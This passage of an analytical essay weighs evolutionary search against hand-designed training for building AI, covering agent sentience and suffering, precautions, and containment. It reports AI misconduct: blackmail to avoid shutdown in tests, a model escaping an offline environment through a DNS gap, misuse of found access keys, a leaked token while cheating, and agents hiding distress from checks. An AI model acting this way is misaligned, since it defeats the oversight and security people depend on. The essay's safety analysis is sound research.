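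Gloor concludes that we can learn little from abstract models about the balance of happiness and suffering, and that it is better to study the lives of individual animals. This approach is sensible for animals such as turtles, but it is harder to apply to an evolved network because nobody knows which of the network's states, if any, are feelings.

### Penalties, simulations and reflexes

One objection is that a negative reward is only a number. POET deducts 100 points when a walker falls, but the walker never receives that number. The search uses it afterwards to adjust the network, so the penalty is more a record of the walker's performance than something the walker undergoes. The case is less clear for a learner that receives rewards as it runs, because they change what it does next.

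Tomasik agrees that the minus sign means little. If an agent lives for a fixed number of steps $T$ and somebody adds a constant $c$ to every reward $r_t$, the total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t + c) = Tc + \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

A robot that gets three penalties of 1 point in 100 steps scores −3. If every step brings 10 extra points, it scores 997, but the best way for it to behave is the same. It would be absurd if the extra points turned a life of suffering into one of joy. So an experimenter could not end an agent's pain by making all its rewards positive.

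Tomasik considers other ways to distinguish pain from pleasure. An agent that could end its own life would have a reason to do so if its future rewards were all negative, but people who know exactly when they will die still feel pain. Another possibility is that pain is what an agent tries to escape and pleasure is what it seeks, but the behavior of a robot that balances a pole fits both seeking an upright pole and avoiding a fallen one.

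Another objection is that simulating a mind may not be enough to produce feeling. The philosopher John Searle compared it to simulating a rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, also implies that an ordinary digital computer has hardly any, whatever program it runs. If either view is right, a search on ordinary computers would cause little or no suffering. Bostrom and Shulman reject both views and expect the truth to be closer to theories such as global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

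The rainstorm example does not settle whether simulated agents could suffer, because simulating some processes actually carries them out, as when a simulated calculator adds. The disagreement is about whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Clune's simulated person is a good argument that pain is like addition, but it concerns an exact copy of a brain. An evolved agent might do many of the things a brain does by quite different means, so it could lack feelings even if the simulated person has them.

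The third objection is that agents can evolve to avoid harm without any distress. People pull a hand away from a hot stove by reflex before they feel the pain. A fixed response was enough to make POET's walkers stand still in front of obstacles, though they may have looked afraid.

Biologists therefore look for more than avoidance. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel found that hermit crabs were more likely to leave a poor shell than a good one after a small electric shock, which suggests they weigh the shock against the value of the shell. This is fairly good evidence that a crab feels pain, but a programmer could write the same trade-off in one line of code. Tomasik makes a similar point about the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-awareness by touching a spot on its own face. A robot could pass by detecting the spot and raising its hand. A search that rewarded agents for either passing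 or failing such tests would probably find similar tricks.

All three objections are convincing for the agents in today's evolutionary experiments, but the third becomes weaker as Clune's programme succeeds. A walker on an obstacle course can rely on reflexes, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to compare dangers and learn from a single mistake. Pain seems to serve largely these purposes in animals. Even then, a sentient agent might not suffer. Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, suggests that creating conscious programs might be a less severe moral catastrophe if they had no reinforcement-based system of pleasure and pain. Agents that learn from rewards are the most likely to have such a system.

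### A sum with 100 billion agents

Suppose that a search runs a million agents in each generation for 100,000 generations. It creates

$$10^6 \times 10^5 = 10^{11}$$

agents, or 100 billion, which is close to the number of people who have ever been born. Suppose also that your credence (your degree of belief) that agents of this kind are sentient is one in 10,000. The expected number of sentient agents is then 10 million. If each lives for an hour, they have about 1,140 years of experience between them, and if they spend a tenth of that time suffering, the expected total is 114 years of suffering.

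| Credence that the agents are sentient | Expected number of sentient agents | Expected experience at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 billion | 114,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,140 years |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 11 years |
| 1 in a billion | 100 | 4 days |

Sensible people could defend any of these rows, yet the first and last results differ by a factor of ten million. The expected number is also misleading. If the agents are all of much the same kind, it is likely that either all of them are sentient or none are, so an expected 10 million means a 99.99% chance of no sentient agents and a 0.01% chance of 100 billion.

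The credence also depends on the size of the search. Byrnes considered learners that take a month to test, and 100,000 generations of those would take more than 8,000 years. Present computers could run only very simple agents in such numbers, and very simple agents deserve a lower credence. The sum also counts near-duplicates separately. Someone who thinks POET's 512 slightly altered walkers have only one walker's worth of experience between them might divide the 100 billion by 512, which leaves fewer than 200 million.

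Tomasik thinks that sentience comes in degrees, so on his view the one in 10,000 could describe how much each agent matters instead of how likely it is to matter at all. He guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more per update than a simple learning program, but a computer can make thousands of updates in the time the fly makes one. The programs on a graduate student's laptop might therefore matter about as much as one insect. He admits that he made up the main number in this estimate.

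Some people reject sums of this kind because a large enough population can make up for almost any lack of evidence. With a credence of one in a trillion, a search that ran $10^{20}$ agents would still have an expected 100 million sentient ones, so a tiny, unsupported guess would outweigh the interests of animals that almost certainly suffer. Other critics object to adding up small harms across individuals, because they do not believe any number of mild headaches could be as bad as one person's agony.

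Clune compares the risk to a 1% chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation, which people would be foolish to ignore. But 1% is a hundred times the credence used here, and astronomers can work out an asteroid's path. The calculation is a poor guide to how much suffering a search would cause. It is more useful for showing what to research, because learning more about sentience could change the answer far more than a better estimate of the number of generations would.

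In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a way to act without such a sum. He asks whether the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore. If it does, he proposes that panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, discuss which precautions are proportionate to the risk. The decision would then not rest on huge numbers alone, but the panels would need evidence about the agents, and at present they would have very little.

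### What the precautions would cost the search

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the strictest proposal, a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Clune's programme would probably fall under the ban, because he says it might create agents with feelings. The ban would give researchers time to learn what signs of consciousness to look for. But it would also delay any benefits of this route to general AI, and the suffering it is meant to prevent might never have occurred anyway.

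Under Bostrom and Shulman's more permissive proposals, people should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation, and governments should regulate AI reproduction so that nobody mass-produces minds without good enough lives. This is demanding for an evolutionary search because it covers every agent the search creates, including the unsuccessful ones, which make up most of the total.

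Tomasik borrows three principles from research on laboratory animals: replace, reduce and refine. Experimenters could replace trial and error with methods that rely less on agents that learn from rewards. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has a language model propose each change, and it found its best coding agent in 80 rounds. But the search may stay close to ideas the language model learned in training. People would also have to ask whether the language model itself could suffer.

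To reduce the number and length of lives, the search could stop unpromising agents early. A thousand agents that live for 1,000 steps each have a million steps of experience. If the search stops the worst 900 after 100 steps, the total falls to 190,000, a cut of 81%. But this would discard learners that start badly and improve later, as POET's jumping walker did.

Stopping an agent early may also harm it, if it had a life worth continuing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. Storing 100 billion agents at one megabyte each would take 100 petabytes, which is expensive but possible.

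Refinement means making each life less unpleasant. Tomasik suggests using rewards instead of punishments, which may not hinder the search when every life has a fixed length. But if an agent behaves and learns exactly as before, there is little reason to think it has stopped suffering. For video games, he suggests training characters in advance and then turning off their learning. An outer search could not turn off learning without giving up inner learners.

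Eiben and colleagues suggest checking a robot's digital genome for safety before anyone builds the robot, and destroying the genome if it fails. Researchers could screen a search's agents for signs of sentience in the same way, if they agreed on the signs. Many of the likely signs, such as sharing information widely within a network or keeping a model of oneself, could also make an agent more intelligent. A strict screen might therefore remove the agents that the search was meant to find.

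Experimenters could instead let the agents live and subtract points for every sign of distress. This might favour agents that suffer less, but it would also favour agents that suffer just as much without showing it. Such agents would pass the test, like the programs in Avida that hid their copying speed, so the experimenters would not know whether the suffering had stopped.

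## Is the evolved route more dangerous than a hand-designed pipeline?

Evolutionary search can produce agents that learn to hide their distress or their cheating, but this counts against it only if the alternative is better. The main alternative is a hand-designed pipeline, the "manual" path that Clune thought in 2019 was probably safer. The comparison is closer than it looked then, because in 2026 laboratories that used ordinary training had serious trouble controlling what they built.

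### How much of the pipeline people design

People design the training process for an ordinary model, but training sets the weights, and any goals the model has are in those weights.

Developers also search over the training process. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained copies of a model on many versions of a dataset and compared the results. If $d$ is a dataset, $\theta_d$ the network it produces and $m$ the rate of misbehaviour in the tests, they were looking for

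$$d^* = \arg\min_d \; m(\theta_d)$$

This has the same form as an outer search, except that people chose most of the variants.

AI increasingly does this work too. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

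The two routes therefore differ mostly in degree. People running an ordinary pipeline compare far fewer variants than an evolutionary search does, and they can usually say how one variant differs from another.

### Control over values

Developers of ordinary models can describe the values they want in words. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before fine-tuning them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had been trained on different documents. A network evolved from scratch could not learn from such documents until it had learned a language.

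Kutasov and colleagues' results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, show how much the content of training matters. In the tests, the model could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
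| Nearly three times as much data of that second kind | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The plain examples of good behaviour come closest to what an outer search does. A program kept only the responses in which the model behaved well, and training on those had little effect. Explanations worked much better. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to 19%. These results suggest that selecting for good behaviour may be a weak way to instil values. But they come from one model, and filtering examples once is much milder than selecting agents over thousands of generations.

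The same research shows the limits of ordinary control. The researchers concluded that the Claude 4 models had misbehaved mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, while the tests let them use tools and act. Training on situations like the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

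One argument for the evolved route is that a search can shape what a learner finds rewarding, as it did for the agents that learned to clean the water in Cleanup. This might produce more robust values than training on examples, but so far the evidence comes from small games. The case for ordinary training is stronger because researchers have measured its effects on capable models, though those effects are inconsistent.

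### Readability

Clune argued that people understand a machine better when they build it piece by piece. This is plausible for the parts people write, but it doesn't help much with learned weights. For years Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break networks into understandable components and explain how they work together. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions a model does not put into words. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team. These decisions are only indirect evidence that full understanding is out of reach, since Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of current safety problems.

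Ordinary language models have one great advantage: people can read the reasoning they write down before they answer. But this advantage is shrinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evolved network that had never learned a human language would have no written reasoning for people to read.

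But a search can also produce something far easier to read than any language model, such as the one-line learning rule DQNReg. So the form of the product matters more than how it was made. The worst case is probably a search that keeps inventing new kinds of network, which worried Ecoffet and colleagues. That worry rests on reasoning, since nobody has yet run such a search at a large scale.

### Stopping and containing a model

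In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training in its ordinary pipeline for two weeks, partly because one of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring that the company then expanded. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

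On 20 September an internal research model escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline while working on a research question. It found a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

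OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are improvements, but OpenAI made them only after the earlier safeguards had failed.

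An evolutionary search might be easier to stop than a hand-designed pipeline, because it has natural breaks between rounds and discarding one agent loses little work. By contrast, OpenAI writes that its stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But a search has many more agents to monitor. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. At that rate, the computing needed for 1,200 unmonitored trials would be enough for only 1,000 monitored ones.

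Faults can also spread before anyone notices them. If an agent and each of its descendants have two offspring, a fault that goes undetected for six generations will be in up to

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 64 = 127$$

agents. Experimenters who keep a family tree can find and delete all 127, but they would lose any useful discoveries those agents had made.

The number of agents matters for containment too. Suppose that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If a search tests $n$ agents and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

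$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

which is about 63% for 10,000 agents. This does not clearly favour ordinary training, however, because reinforcement learning also gives a model a huge number of attempts at its tasks.

The best argument for the evolved route is that its agents may know very little about the outside world. A walker in POET receives 24 numbers as input and never learns about passwords or people, while language models learn about both before they start to act. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents used access keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. An agent that evolved in an invented world would initially be much less able to do this, but people would have to teach it about the real world before it could do most useful jobs.

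Most of the 2026 incidents involved ordinary models, but this does not show that evolution is safer, because nearly all capable agents come from ordinary training. Human mistakes also caused some of the failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems because a test environment was misconfigured. An evolved agent in the same environment would have had the same opportunity.

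OpenAI now thinks developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make such documents as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new levels of capability bring new complexity. The problem would be worse for a search that produced 100,000 agents. Nobody could write a document for each agent, so a single document would have to cover the rules of the search, and developers may not be able to infer much about the agents from those rules.

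### Sudden progress

Clune wrote that no amount of computation spent on recognising images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly make a computer sentient, but that a search with the right ingredients might. But ordinary training has produced unwelcome surprises. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and this evidence helped prompt the slowdown.

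But OpenAI noticed in time to react. It postponed its largest planned training run and did smaller ones first to see how the models behaved. This precaution works if small runs resemble large ones. In Clune's scenario they do not, because the search produces little of interest until somebody adds the last ingredient. The search for Lion had a mild version of this problem, since programs that kept improving on small tasks often got worse on large ones.

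The argument that a search is more likely to jump is therefore reasonable, but the searches run so far have improved step by step. The difference between the routes may also shrink as AI takes over more of ordinary research. Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that progress speeds up as AI does more of the work because AI is much faster than people. Thickstun noted that earlier attempts to have models train new AI systems brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps.

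### Starting again with changes

Ordinary pipelines have their clearest advantage when something goes wrong and developers want to change one thing and try again. In the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), one attempt at fixing a model's behaviour took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

Repeating a nested search takes much more computation, because every change to its rules requires new generations of learners. If one learner's life takes an hour on one chip and the search needs 100,000 lives, a full repeat takes 100,000 chip-hours, 200,000 times as much as that half-hour attempt. This comparison is a little unfair, since training a large model also takes a huge amount of computation and developers usually redo only the last stages. Experimenters could likewise restart a search from saved agents,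 but those agents would keep whatever goals they already had.

Clune saw a benefit in repeating searches because different runs would probably produce very different minds, which researchers could compare to learn which features intelligence requires and which are accidental. That would be valuable science, but the half-hour experiment would be more useful to a developer who needs to fix a dangerous fault this week.

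### When a language model proposes the changes

In most recent searches, a language model proposes the changes, so the search draws on much human knowledge. For example, the hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues write their changes in ordinary Python. A person can read these changes far more easily than the cluttered programs that random mutation produced in the search for Lion.

The disadvantage is that a language model may have a purpose, whereas a random mutation has none. Suppose that disabling the safety check in a 1,000-line program requires deleting three particular lines. There are about 166 million ways to choose three lines, so a random mutation that deletes three would very rarely pick the right ones. A language model that can read the code could find them in one attempt. Evolution can sometimes delete them gradually, but only if the first deletions don't lower the program's score.

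Every variant also shares the faults of the model that wrote it. Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A proposer with these faults could easily reason its way to removing a check that lowers its score. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI model trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task published a researcher's access token in a public code repository. Having a different model review each change might catch some of these problems, but models trained on similar data may miss the same ones.

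There is also encouraging evidence. The automated researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce each of ten known faults, such as deception or flattery. Each researcher proposed a method, trained a model with it, and kept whatever raised scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the search had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the automated researchers from the humans' ideas did not improve the results.

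This outer search makes models safer, and the independent checks make the result fairly convincing. But it worked on faults people already knew how to measure. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for a fault no one has thought of, or for a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test.

### Which safeguards a mixed design keeps

Developers can let a search change some parts of a system and keep others fixed, and their choice determines what they can still check.

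| Design | What people can read | Tests outside the search's control | How to undo a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rewrites the code around a frozen language model | Every change | Yes | Restore earlier code |
| Search also rewrites its own improvement procedure | Every change, though its later effects may be unclear | Yes, if people keep them fixed | Restore earlier code and recheck whatever the procedure wrote |
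| AI proposes training methods for an ordinary model | The method, but not what the network learned | Yes | Retrain from the original model |
| Search finds a short learning formula | The formula, but not what the network learned | Yes | Change the formula and retrain |
| Search invents networks, learning rules and worlds | Possibly very little | Only those that people add | Go back to earlier agents or start again |

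Keeping the language model frozen helps most, because developers can test it once and then concentrate on the code around it. But its safety training can become less effective as new instructions or memories build up in the surrounding system. Letting people read all the changes also helps, but only if someone reads them. An instruction to skip a security check spread among hyperagents even though it was written in plain English.

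Developers lose the most control when the system can alter the means of overseeing it, including what Pu and colleagues call its auditing and rollback procedures. They can avoid this with fairly little effort by keeping the tests, the records and the off switch on a separate system that the search cannot edit. Zhang and colleagues did much of this in their main experiments, and also ran everything in isolated environments.

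These restrictions make a search less open-ended, which is a drawback for anyone who shares Clune's ambitions. But today's most successful searches already have them, so developers would lose little by keeping them for now.

### An experiment that could settle part of the question

The two routes are hard to compare because hand-designed pipelines have produced capable models, while the evolved route has produced mostly small programs. Researchers could instead compare two sets of equally capable agents. They would train one set directly on the coin game with a standard method and obtain the other from a nested search. Both sets would use networks of the same size and, during training, find the coin only at the right-hand end. Researchers would then pair agents that score equally well on new levels of the same kind.

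They would compare the pairs in three ways:

1. *Wrong goals.* Researchers move the coin and count how often each agent skilfully runs past it.
2. *Hours needed to interpret the agent.* Teams that do not know where an agent came from study it until they can predict, nine times out of ten, what it will do in a level nobody has run.
3. *Response to correction.* Researchers penalise an agent whenever it passes the coin and count the penalties it needs before it changes course. They then stop the penalties and check whether the old habit comes back.

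The comparison needs a third set of agents because the evolved agents would differ from the hand-designed ones in two ways. A search found them, and they keep learning as they run. The third set would also keep learning, but by a rule that people wrote. If only the evolved agents pursued the wrong goal unusually often, the search would be the likely cause. If the third set did so too, the likely cause would be continued learning.

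The experiment needs a fair number of agents. If a share $p_1$ of one set and $p_2$ of another have the wrong goal, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

agents in each set. That is about 20 if the shares are 20% and 60%, but almost 80 if they are 20% and 40%. Each evolved agent should come from a separate search, since agents from the same search are relatives and may share a goal for that reason. Interpretation would be the slowest part. At 40 hours per agent, three sets of 20 would take 2,400 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

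The search would also use far more computing than direct training. Pu and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing improvement procedures give them equal budgets and separately report the total computing used. They find that studies of reused improvement procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether people can still intervene. The penalties in this experiment would help fill that gap.

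Agents this simple could not plan a deception, so one round would provide little evidence about the most serious danger. Researchers could repeat the experiment with harder games and larger networks. If the evolved agents took more and more hours to interpret, or more and more penalties to correct, while the directly trained ones did not, that would be a good reason to stop scaling up the search.
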